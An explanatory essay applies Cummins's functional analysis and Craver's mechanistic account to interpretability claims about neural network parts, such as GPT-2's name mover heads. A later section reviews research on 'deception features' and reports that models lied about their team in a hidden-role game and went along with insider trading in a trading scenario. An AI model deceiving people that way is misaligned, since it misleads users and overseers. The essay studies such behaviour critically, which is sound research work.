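# Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation applied to the parts of neural networks

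## What does it mean to say that a part of a neural network does something?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often billions, that an automatic training process has adjusted. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the computation inside a trained network produces its output. Many of their findings are claims about a part of the network, such as that it detects curves or tracks whether a quotation is still open. Two accounts from the philosophy of science help clarify what such claims mean, though neither was developed with language models in mind. Functional analysis, which Robert Cummins set out in 1975, explains what a system can do by what its parts contribute. Mechanistic explanation, in Carl Craver's version, adds conditions on which parts belong in the explanation and how they work together.

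GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it rates "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to a group of the model's parts called attention heads. They concluded that three of those heads copy names, a claim that can serve as the example here.

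"This attention head copies names" could mean that the head computes a mapping from an input name to an output that favours the same name, which is a claim about arithmetic. It could also mean that the head contributes to something the whole network can do, such as finishing the sentence about Mary, which is a claim about the head's place in a larger system. Or it could mean that the head is there for copying names, as people say that a heart is there for pumping blood, which seems to be a claim about the head's history. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and they need different evidence.

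Researchers now make claims about what a component does so routinely that they have begun to automate the work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI agent observes a component, proposes a "functional role" for it, tests the proposal and picks a label from a fixed list.

### The parts of a language model

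The neuron is the smallest part with its own name. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The weights stay fixed after training, while the neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the input. Networks stack these operations in layers, and each layer's output feeds the next.

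GPT-2 small is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers has a block of neurons, which handles each position separately, and twelve attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, for a total of 144 heads. A final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

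A head's work divides into choosing where to take information from and choosing what to pass on. Some of its weights determine a number A(t, s), the share of attention that position t gives to position s. Two further matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head passes on. If x(s) is the residual stream at position s, the head adds this vector to the stream at position t:

Σₛ A(t, s) · W_O W_V x(s)

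The product W_O W_V does not depend on the sentence, so a researcher can test the mapping by itself. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first block of neurons, and multiplied it by this product, as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, the same name was among the top five logits in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

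That result depends on a choice about what counts as copying. Elhage and colleagues found no general definition that satisfied them and settled on a summary based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the matrix that runs from input tokens through a head to the logits, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. Yet a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it supposedly copies. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues also saw heads that passed on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense, though not of any particular word. The top-five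 test for names is reasonable, but even the most purely arithmetical reading of the claim depends on choosing it.

Neurons and heads are parts because engineers built the network out of them. Researchers also pick out parts that engineers did not design, especially directions in the space of activations. A direction is a pattern across many activations that may be strong on one input and weak on another. The usual word for such a part is "feature", but the word has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things it can refer to. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that it sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as a curve in an image, rather than to anything inside the model. "Component" is a safer general term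 for any part of a network to which someone might assign a role, whether a neuron, a head, a direction or a set of weights.

### How training sets the weights

Engineers decide how many layers and heads a network has and how they connect. They do not decide what the weights are. Training, as Trott outlines it in *How a model got its weights*, typically starts from random weights and updates them in ways that should improve the prediction of tokens. At each step the training program runs the network on some text and computes a loss, which for a language model is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The program then works out, for every weight w, how steeply the loss L would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

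w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it a huge number of times. The procedure doesn't refer to names, copying or what any particular head should do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

No one designed the Name Mover Heads to copy names. If they are nonetheless there *for* copying, this is presumably because copying names lowered the loss during training, so gradient descent built up and kept the weights that do it. Wang and colleagues offer a similar guess about the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to and so, in the example, work against the right answer. They suggest that these heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid a very high loss when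 it is wrong.

Hedging could reduce the model's average loss. Suppose a model gives the likelier name a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.1 each time the likelier name is right and lowers it by about 2.3 each time it is wrong, so the move reduces average loss if the likelier name is wrong more than about once in 25 cases. But this shows only that hedging could have helped during training. Wang and colleagues studied the finished model, and they present the idea as speculation. They measured the negative heads' mapping and their effect on the task. The heads score 98% on a reversed version of the copying test, against 12% for an average head, and they harm performance on the task. A component's mapping and effect can therefore be well established while its purpose remains a guess.

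### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers can test whether a head contributes to finishing the sentence by changing that head, leaving the weights of every other component alone, and running the network again.

The bluntest such experiment is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is a plain sum of 5 from head A, 2 from head B and −1 from everything else, making 6. Setting A's output to zero leaves 1. But suppose A also boosts names in general, so that it adds an average of 2 to the logit for "Mary" over many similar sentences about other people. Replacing A's output with that average leaves 3. The head's contribution is therefore 5 by zero ablation and 3 by mean ablation, and only the 3 depends on Mary being in the sentence. Wang and colleagues used averages for this kind of reason. Zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on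 a head's usual output, and zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. Real networks are also more complicated than this sum, because later components take the altered output as input and change their own outputs in response.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one sentence, stores a component's activation, then runs the network on a second sentence with the stored activation in place and measures how the output changes. Path patching is a refinement that replaces only what passes along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues used it to find heads that affect the output without going through other heads. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. They then patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The difference fell sharply when they patched heads 9.6, 9.9 and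 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero), which are called the Name Mover Heads. It rose when they patched 10.7 and 11.10, the negative heads.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations instead of replacing them. For example, to make a model more likely to refuse requests, a researcher can average its activations over prompts that it refuses, subtract the average over prompts that it answers, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Barez and colleagues report that such interventions can strongly change how often models refuse. They treat success as evidence that the vector's direction influences refusal, but warn against treating it as an explanation of how refusal works.

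A similar warning applies to ablation and patching. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues, the same effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. If ablating a head lowers the logit for "Mary", the head may copy the name, or it may only mark the name's position for a later head that copies it. The case for the Name Mover Heads is stronger because it rests on more than one experiment. The patching isolated their direct effect on the output, their attention fell mostly on the right name (0.59 on average), and the copying test showed what they pass on when they attend to a name.

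### Circuits, mechanisms and the word "mechanistic"

A head does nothing useful alone, so researchers usually describe it as a member of a circuit. A diagram of the network's computation has a box for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds another. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a portion of this diagram whose boxes and arrows jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for sentences like the one about Mary contains 26 heads. In the survey, a mechanism is the organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce the behaviour, and a circuit is a common way of describing one. The two should be kept distinct because a circuit can leave out parts of the mechanism it describes.

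The survey's definition is close to the one in philosophy. Williams and colleagues, who draw on Craver among others, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. The claim that an attention head copies names gives an entity (the head) and an activity (copying), but not yet how they are organised to produce a phenomenon.

"Mechanistic" itself is a less reliable guide. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set the study of circuits in image models apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find that the term has since spread to four uses:

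- research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's intermediate states
- any research that describes a model's internals, causal or not
- work by the particular community that grew up around Olah's project and AI safety
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

Only the causal use concerns what a researcher has shown. Some would restrict it further by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the finding about the Name Mover Heads would not qualify without the rest of the circuit, because it does not explain how the heads come to attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

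### How a part came to be there, and how the system works now

To explain why a network contains a head that copies names, we must mention training, but the finished weights alone could in principle be enough to explain how the network answers "Mary". Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that philosophers had confused these two kinds of explanation. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, whose work dominated the subject, had assumed that stating a part's function explains why the part is present. Cummins replied that circulation does not explain why vertebrates have hearts. An artificial pump would circulate the blood too, and what the heart does is not one of the causes of its presence.

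The function of an artefact's part does seem to explain why the part is there, but Cummins held that it does so only by supplying somebody's reason for putting it there. The upright of a sundial, for example, is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time. Suppose instead that a fragment of a ruined building fell onto a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by its shadow ever since. The stone now has the function of an upright, but that function does not explain how it got there. On Cummins's view, a function can explain the behaviour of the system that contains the part, which is the second reading of "copies names", the one about contribution. A trained head fits neither case neatly. Nobody placed it, but it did not get there by accident either, since gradient descent adjusted its weights according to their effect on the loss.

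McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, accepts much of Cummins's criticism of earlier accounts but disputes the claim that a part's origin is irrelevant to its function. Among interpretability researchers, Naomi Saphra makes a related objection in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient against methods that look only at a model's final state. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra also warned that structures that look important may be vestigial, left over from earlier in training and no longer in use. That is a good reason to study training. It also partly supports Cummins, because calling a structure vestigial implies that its origin and its present contribution differ, and finding out its present contribution still takes an experiment on the present model.

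In neuroscience, Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) asks what separates an explanation of how a brain does something from a description that merely fits the data, and how to tell which parts belong in the explanation. The heart makes sounds as well as pumping blood, but the sounds don't belong in an explanation of circulation. In GPT-2 small, all 144 attention heads run on every sentence and nearly all of them add something to the residual stream, so a head's activity alone doesn't show that it belongs in the explanation of a particular behavior.

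## How does Cummins's functional analysis explain what a system can do?

Cummins found in Hempel and Nagel the assumption that a thing's function explains why it is present. Most philosophers who wrote about functions also assumed that a function consists of those effects that help a larger system do something or stay in some condition. Cummins noticed that hardly anyone had argued for either assumption. He rejected both and developed his own account from the reasons they fail.

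### Explaining the part and explaining the system

Hempel's example was the heartbeat, whose function is to circulate the blood and not to make sounds. He separated the two effects by saying that circulation secures something the organism needs in order to work properly (nutrients arrive and waste leaves), while the sounds do not. He also held that explaining something means deducing it. So if the heartbeat's function explains its presence, there should be a good argument with the heartbeat as its conclusion. Hempel's attempt runs roughly as follows:

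1. The animal is working adequately.
2. It can work adequately only if nutrients arrive and waste leaves.
3. If it had a heartbeat, nutrients would arrive and waste would leave.
4. So it has a heartbeat.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than a heart might do the same job. We could strengthen line 3 to say that nutrients would arrive *only* if the animal had a heartbeat. The argument would then be valid, but line 3 would be false, because an artificial pump can also deliver nutrients. Nagel defended the stronger version by arguing that, as far as anyone knows, chlorophyll is necessary for photosynthesis in green plants. Cummins replied that this defence fails for other examples, including hearts and any organ with a working duplicate, such as a kidney.

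Even a sound deduction may not explain its conclusion. We can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. Cummins accepted that biologists can infer the presence of chlorophyll from photosynthesis, since chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis. But this means that chlorophyll helps explain photosynthesis, not the reverse. Similarly, a researcher who sees GPT-2 small answer "Mary" may infer that some part of it copies names. If so, the copying helps explain the answer, but the answer doesn't explain how that part got there.

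Natural selection may seem to rescue the old view, since organs that do useful things help their owners to survive. Cummins's counterexample was the contractile vacuole, a structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Some marine species have it too, although their problem with water is the reverse. The vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both, so pumping out excess water can't be that explanation. Selection, on his view, removes bad genetic plans from a population without changing what any plan specifies. (Gradient descent differs in this respect, since it does alter the individual network.)

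The assumption about effects rules out too little, because almost any effect of a part contributes to something the larger system does. The heartbeat makes the circulatory system audible, and the appendix makes people vulnerable to appendicitis. To exclude such effects, we need to know which of the system's activities are relevant to functions. We can't define these as the activities involved in working properly, because a thing works properly when it performs its functions, and functions are what we are trying to define. We can't define them as the activities that promote health or survival either. Some salmon die from using their sex organs, yet those organs have a function. Adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but nobody counts that among its functions.

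Contribution to the survival of the species is a better criterion for function, but Cummins asked what we would say about pigeons if flying stopped helping their species survive. Their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly, and biologists would still want to know how wings do this. So a capacity can be worth explaining whether or not it benefits anyone. By the same reasoning, a researcher can analyse a language model's capacity to deceive as readily as its capacity to finish a sentence about Mary.

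### Laws and analyses

When we say that a part has a function, we imply, among other things, that it has a disposition. If the heart's function is to pump, there must be circumstances in which it would pump. Dispositions need explaining because only some things have a given disposition. Salt, for example, dissolves in water, but sand does not. Cummins distinguished two strategies for explaining dispositions.

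The subsumption strategy explains a disposition by bringing it under a general law. Cummins's example was "elevancy", a word coined by the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy for an object's tendency to rise in water of its own accord. An elevant object is less dense than water. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes up on a submerged object with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. For an elevant object, this force is greater than the object's own weight, so the object rises when released. The explanation doesn't depend on how the object's parts are arranged, so it works for both a cork and a sealed empty bottle. The same laws also apply to things that sink.

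The analytical strategy breaks the disposition down into other dispositions, which may belong to the object's parts. Scientists who explain things this way tend to call dispositions capacities, and Cummins did the same. On an assembly line, each worker or machine can perform a limited task, and the line can make the product because performing those tasks in a certain organised way produces it. Cummins called this organisation a program, by which he meant only that someone could write it down as a flow chart. Similarly, each symbol in a circuit diagram stands for any object with a certain capacity, whatever its material, and the lines between the symbols specify the program.

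Functional analysis can be combined with explanation by general laws. A biologist divides an organism into circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, then divides those into organs, and continues until the remaining capacities are simple enough for general laws to explain. In a neural network, the analysis continues down to multiplying, adding and replacing negative sums with zero. An interpretability researcher can usually stop there and leave it to electrical engineers to explain how the chip performs these operations.

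Cummins later became more hostile to laws. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), he argued that they describe what happens but never explain why. He compared explaining by laws to the reasoning of Molière's doctors, who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". In the McGurk effect, for instance, the movements of a speaker's mouth can change which consonant a listener hears. Citing the effect to explain why somebody misheard a consonant only repeats the observation in general terms. His criticism seems too harsh in the case of a floating object, since Archimedes' principle does much more than state that the object tends to rise. But the warning is fair for specialised systems like brains and trained networks, whose regularities hold because of how their parts are organised.

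### The definition

A function, for Cummins, is a capacity that does some work in an explanation of the analytical kind. His definition has five variables: a part x, something φ that the part does, a system s that contains the part, a capacity ψ of that system, and an analytical account A of how the system is able to ψ. Relative to A, the function of x in s is to φ if and only if:

- x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
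- A is an appropriate and adequate account of s's capacity to ψ, and relies in part on x's capacity to φ in s.

For the heart, φ is pumping, s is the circulatory system, and ψ is transporting food, oxygen and wastes. The usual account of how the circulatory system transports these things relies on the heart's capacity to pump, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that account. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because no analysis in use relies on the noise. Cummins thought it would stop sounding wrong if psychologists explained some mental disposition by the heart's regular thump.

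For GPT-2 small, x might be head 9.9, φ copying names, and ψ giving the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. A would be the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Copying is then the head's role function, which means it is something the head does that helps explain what the network can do. The head's history isn't part of the definition. Neither is ablation, so the effect of removing a part is evidence about its function but doesn't define it.

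Functions are relative to an account, so a statement such as "this head copies names" is incomplete without one, though readers normally infer the account from context. The omission matters if, for example, Cummins's assembly line makes several products. A worker's capacity to fit hinges may be irrelevant to one product and essential to another, so whether fitting hinges is the worker's function depends on which product's assembly we want to explain.

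What counts as part of a system is relative in the same way. Glial cells, the cells in the brain other than neurons, are part of the brain, but Cummins counted them as part of the nervous system only if their capacities help explain how an organism responds to stimuli, coordinates its movements and so on. Likewise, an attention head can be part of GPT-2 small without being part of the system that completes sentences about Mary.

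A functional analysis need not divide a system into physical parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and the whole cook does the stirring, pouring and heating. In the 2000 paper Cummins used the example of multiplying 27 by 32 on paper. This breaks down into steps such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1, but as far as anyone knows, no component of the person has the capacity to multiply 2 by 7. He concluded that we should keep the analysis of a capacity separate from the analysis of the thing that has it. He added that the two must eventually connect, because otherwise we have no reason to think we have found how this particular system does the task.

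### A network with thirteen variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough for us to check all this by hand. They use it to illustrate causal abstraction, a way of mapping a detailed causal model onto a simpler one. The network performs a version of a task from research on animal and infant cognition. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, either "same" or "different". A pair of identical diamonds matches a pair of identical faces. A diamond and a square match a smiling face and a frowning one, since the objects in each pair differ. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees succeed only with explicit symbolic help, and pigeons have not shown success.

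The network takes two pairs of numbers, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄). The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(a − b), k₂ = ReLU(b − a), k₃ = a, k₄ = b

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

Here a stands for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. The verdict is "match" when y is 0 and "no match" when y is positive.

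Suppose first that each of the four inputs is either 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible combinations. At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum a is the gap between x₁ and x₂, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. Likewise, b is the gap between the other two inputs. Each row of the table covers four of the 16 combinations.

| x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ | k₄ | y | Verdict |
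|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no match |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no match |
| unequal | unequal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | match |

The minus signs in front of 0.99 are essential. With plus signs, y would be 1.98 in the bottom row, and the network would get those four inputs wrong. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which this one simplifies, also has these minus signs.

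In Cummins's sense of analysis, the capacity ψ is giving the right verdict on the 16 inputs. The network has this capacity because h₁ and h₂ compare one pair, h₃ and h₄ compare the other, and later variables compare the results. Relative to this analysis, h₁ and h₂ together have the function of registering whether x₁ and x₂ differ. The function of h₁ alone is to register only that x₁ is larger than x₂.

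Zero ablation confirms this. Setting h₁ to zero makes the network treat x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 as an equal pair, which changes its answer on four inputs. Setting both h₁ and h₂ to zero makes it treat the first pair as equal on every input, which changes eight answers. Removing k₁ and k₂ also changes eight, because the network then outputs "match" every time. Removing k₃ and k₄ changes none, although at least one of them is above zero on 12 of the 16 inputs. Without them, y rises from 0.01 to 1 whenever the answer is "no match", but the answer depends only on whether y is above zero.

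Relative to the account just given, k₃ and k₄ have no function. But the network also accepts other numbers, and it classifies some of them correctly only because of k₃ and k₄. For example, both pairs in the input (3, 1, 2, 1) are unequal, so the right verdict is "match". The gaps are 2 and 1, so k₁ is 1, k₂ is 0, k₃ is 2 and k₄ is 1. The sum inside the last ReLU is 1 − 2.97, which is negative, so y is 0 and the network answers correctly. Without k₃ and k₄, y would be 1 and the verdict would be wrong.

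k₃ and k₄ stop the sizes of the gaps from affecting the network's answer. The sum k₁ + k₂ is the difference between the two gaps, and k₃ + k₄ is their total. If only one pair is unequal, the difference equals the total, so subtracting 99% of the total leaves something above zero. If both pairs are unequal, the difference is smaller than the total by twice the smaller gap. The subtraction then leaves nothing above zero, unless one gap is more than 199 times the other, in which case even the intact network fails. Without k₃ and k₄, the network tests whether the gaps have the same size, which is a different capacity. The two capacities give the same answers when every input is 0 or 1. When the inputs can be any whole numbers from 0 to 3, the intact network gets all 256 combinations right, while the ablated one gets 88 wrong.

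So k₃ and k₄ have a role relative to the wider capacity but not the narrower one, although the network and its weights are the same. A researcher who ablates a component and sees no change has learned only about its role in the capacity that the test inputs exercised. The component may still have a role in another capacity, and the dataset may not contain the inputs needed to test for it.

The 16 inputs are also too few to show which analysis is true of the network. A system could give the same 16 verdicts by counting the 1s and answering "match" whenever the count is even. That is a good analysis of the task, but it is false of this network, which has no part that counts 1s. Cummins gave a similar example in the 2000 paper. One machine multiplies by the method children learn at school, and another by repeated addition. Both can multiply, but the second takes twice as long to multiply by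 24 as by 12. This difference in timing is a side effect of little interest in itself, but we can use it to tell which analysis is true of which machine. We can use the input (3, 1, 2, 1) in the same way for the network. Its numbers add up to 7, so a system that checked whether the total was even would answer "no match".

Geiger and colleagues likewise think that a good computational explanation should help us predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If a child compares shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to manage shapes and arrows too. If the child fails, we should doubt that we had found the right competence.

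They built this network by hand and do not expect trained networks to look like it. *Causal Abstraction* says that looking at the weights of a network trained on a version of the same task gives no insight into whether it implements the three comparisons. Cummins had already observed that people can train a network to do something they have no idea how to do themselves, and may afterwards have little idea how the network does it. His definition specifies what a correct analysis would look like but gives no method for finding one.

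### How much an analysis explains

Cummins himself pointed out that his definition seems to allow some functions that nobody wants. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise. The heart can beat at different rates, which explains why the noise can have different tempos. This explanation is true and has the form of an analysis, so the definition seems to imply that the heart's function is to produce a throbbing sound of variable tempo.

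Cummins answered that analyses differ in how much they explain, and he gave three measures. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that:

- the analysing capacities are less sophisticated than the capacity they explain
- they are different in type from it
- the program that organises them is complex

The three measures are connected, because when what the whole can do differs greatly from what its parts can do, the parts need a lot of organisation to produce it. Cummins's best case was computation, in which parts that can store ones and zeros can solve logic problems when suitably organised. An analysis of the noise made by the circulatory system does badly on all three measures, because the parts also make noises and their organisation amounts to little more than making them at the same time.

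He admitted that this gives no sharp line between real functions and spurious ones, and called the result "philosophically disappointing". It does mean that two true analyses of the same capacity can differ greatly in value. Describing the thirteen-variable network as three comparisons is informative, but it explains a capacity to judge sameness by simpler capacities of the same kind. Describing it as subtracting, adding and discarding negative numbers is a better explanation. None of those operations is a judgement of sameness, and the capacity depends mostly on how they are connected, as changing the sign of two weights shows. The network is still small and its program short, so we shouldn't expect the explanation to be very deep.

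### Explaining deception by a "deception feature"

Suppose someone explains why a language model sometimes deceives people by saying that it contains a deception feature, a direction in its activations that makes it deceive. By Cummins's measures, this analysis is very weak. The feature's supposed capacity is as sophisticated as the model's and of the same type, and there is no organisation because there is only one part. As it stands, the explanation is hard to distinguish from saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

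Research on such features is usually more careful than that, but it can run into the same difficulty. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They used transcoders, which are trained to approximate what a model's blocks of neurons do, using features that people can more easily interpret. In a typical prompt, the model's instructions included a random string that had to stay hidden, and the user then asked for it. Lim and colleagues started from words such as "hidden" and "private", traced the features those words activated, and kept any feature that flipped the model's response when steered. This gave them 112 deception features. Turning down the ten that occurred most often made the model reveal the string in every case where it had been withholding it.

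This strong effect shows where to intervene, but it is less clear what it explains. Lim and colleagues had selected the features because steering them flipped responses, so the effect is not surprising. Turning the ten features *up* made 21% of the non-deceptive responses deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive ones non-deceptive, which is odd if the features produce deception. And because they counted every response that didn't reveal the string as deceptive, a model that openly said "I can't tell you that" would have counted as deceiving the user. They acknowledge that there is no standard definition of a deception feature, but a more basic problem is that the capacity they measured looks more like keeping a secret when told to than like deception.

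Specifying a capacity can take substantial work, as Cummins stressed in his 2000 paper, using the example of understanding Chinese. Deception is at least as hard to specify. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) separates deception that a prompt orders from deception that a scenario only rewards, and within each it separates leaving out the truth from making something up. A network may not produce all four kinds of deception in the same way.

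There is some evidence that it matters. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put language models in a game with hidden teams, at a point where lying about their own team would help them win. All 38 models lied at least once. In the Gemma model whose internals were examined, most features automatically labelled as related to deception stayed inactive during the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. Turning more than 100 deception-related features up and down in Llama 3.3 70B did not stop it from lying, although the same method applied to a feature for bananas could stop it from mentioning bananas. The samples were small, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. These findings need not conflict with the results on Qwen3-4B, because withholding a string on instruction and lying about one's team are different capacities, and a component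 can have a role in one without having a role in the other.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success in a simulated stock-trading scenario, where the overall pattern of activations separated responses that went along with insider trading from refusals. A pattern like that could be useful for prediction without explaining anything. Cummins noted in the 2000 paper that sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions.

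A better analysis of the hidden string case might include one component that finds the string in the instructions, one that marks it as something to withhold, one that detects that the user is asking for it, and one that then lowers the logits of its tokens. This is only a guess at how a model might do it. But each of those capacities is simpler than deception and different in type, and they would have to work in the right order, so the analysis would do reasonably well on all three of Cummins's measures. It would also predict, for example, that disabling the component that detects the question would leave the string marked but not suppressed. The list would have to change for the game, because there the model must produce a false answer as well as withhold a true one.

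Lim and colleagues began to describe the organisation by mapping which of the ten features feed into which others. The two most connected were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", and steering them together had a much larger effect than steering other pairs from the ten. But the map explains rather little, because "obscuring information" is nearly a synonym for the behaviour we wanted to understand. We would need to know what that feature computes, from which inputs, and how later components use the result.

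## What does Craver's mechanistic account add to Cummins's?

Cummins relied on organisation to separate informative analyses from trivial ones, but he said little about what organisation is, except that a flow chart could represent it. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, objected that this leaves role functions underspecified. He accepted Cummins's three measures as signs of an interesting analysis, but thought they didn't explain what makes it interesting. He therefore restricted Cummins's "systems" to mechanisms and described in detail how mechanisms are organised.

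### Entities, activities and their organisation

Craver, Peter Machamer and Lindley Darden had defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are parts, such as the heart, the kidneys and the veins, and the activities are what those parts do, alone or together. Cummins spoke of capacities, but a part can have a capacity without ever using it, and Craver wanted a word for what parts do when the mechanism is working.

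On Craver's view, to fully specify a part's role in a mechanism, we have to say which parts it acts on and which act on it, where it is, what shape it has, and when it acts. The heart, for example, sits between the vessels that bring blood in and those that take it away, and its shape lets it work like a bellows. Blood passes through the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body, and a heart that beats at the wrong rate is a medical problem. These requirements make a claim about a role easier to refute, since a part in the wrong place, or active at the wrong time, can't have the role.

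Much of this carries over to GPT-2 small. The physical location of its heads doesn't matter, but their connections are fixed. While the model computes a single next token, a head in layer 9 can't supply information to a head in layer 7, because layer 7 comes earlier. Heads can also take information only from the current and earlier positions in the text. So in the sentence about Mary and John, no component at the first "John" can detect that the name is repeated, because the second "John" comes later. Facts like these rule out some roles before anyone runs an experiment. Rate and duration don't carry over, because a chip that took twice as long to compute layer 9 would produce the same logits.

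### Gin, blood and thirteen variables

For a sharper idea of organisation, Craver turned to the philosopher William Wimsatt, who had asked when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Let ψ be a property of the whole that depends on properties of the parts. On Wimsatt's tests, ψ is a mere aggregate if:

- ψ stays the same when we rearrange the parts or swap them for one another
- ψ changes at most in amount when we add or remove parts
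- ψ stays the same when we take the whole apart and put it back together
- the parts do not cooperate or inhibit one another in ways that affect ψ

Craver's example of an aggregate is the volume of a glass of neat gin. Stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, pouring or sipping it changes only the amount, and the portions of gin don't interact to produce the volume. The circulatory system's delivery of oxygen isn't an aggregate, because the heart and kidneys can't swap their jobs of pumping and filtering, we can remove very little without stopping the whole system, and the organs excite and inhibit one another.

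We can try the tests on the thirteen-variable network that checks whether two pairs match. Swapping the outputs of h₁ and h₂ changes none of its 16 answers, because the network only uses their sum. Swapping the outputs of h₁ and h₃, which deal with different pairs, makes it answer incorrectly for (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Similarly, we can shuffle the heads within a layer of GPT-2 small without any effect, provided that each keeps its own weights, because they share a residual stream. Moving a head to another layer would usually change what the model does.

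Removing k₁ and k₂ makes every answer "match", which is not a weaker version of the same capacity. But half of the 16 answers are still right, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would see it fall, much as the level of gin does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mention an early finding called graceful degradation, in which a network's performance tends to decline gradually when researchers disable its units at random. On this test, then, a network can closely resemble a glass of gin, though this may be partly because "performance" is an average over many inputs.

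The third test is awkward for software. We can save a network's weights to disk and reload them without harm, but only because the file records where each weight belongs. Looking at what the pieces do separately is more informative. Half a glass of gin is still gin, but x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂, cut out of the network, register whether two numbers differ, which isn't half of a judgement about whether two pairs match.

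Interaction is the clearest case. When h₂ is 0, raising h₁ from 0 to 1 changes the verdict from "match" to "no match" if the second pair is equal, and from "no match" to "match" if it is unequal. No single score for h₁'s contribution will therefore be right for every input.

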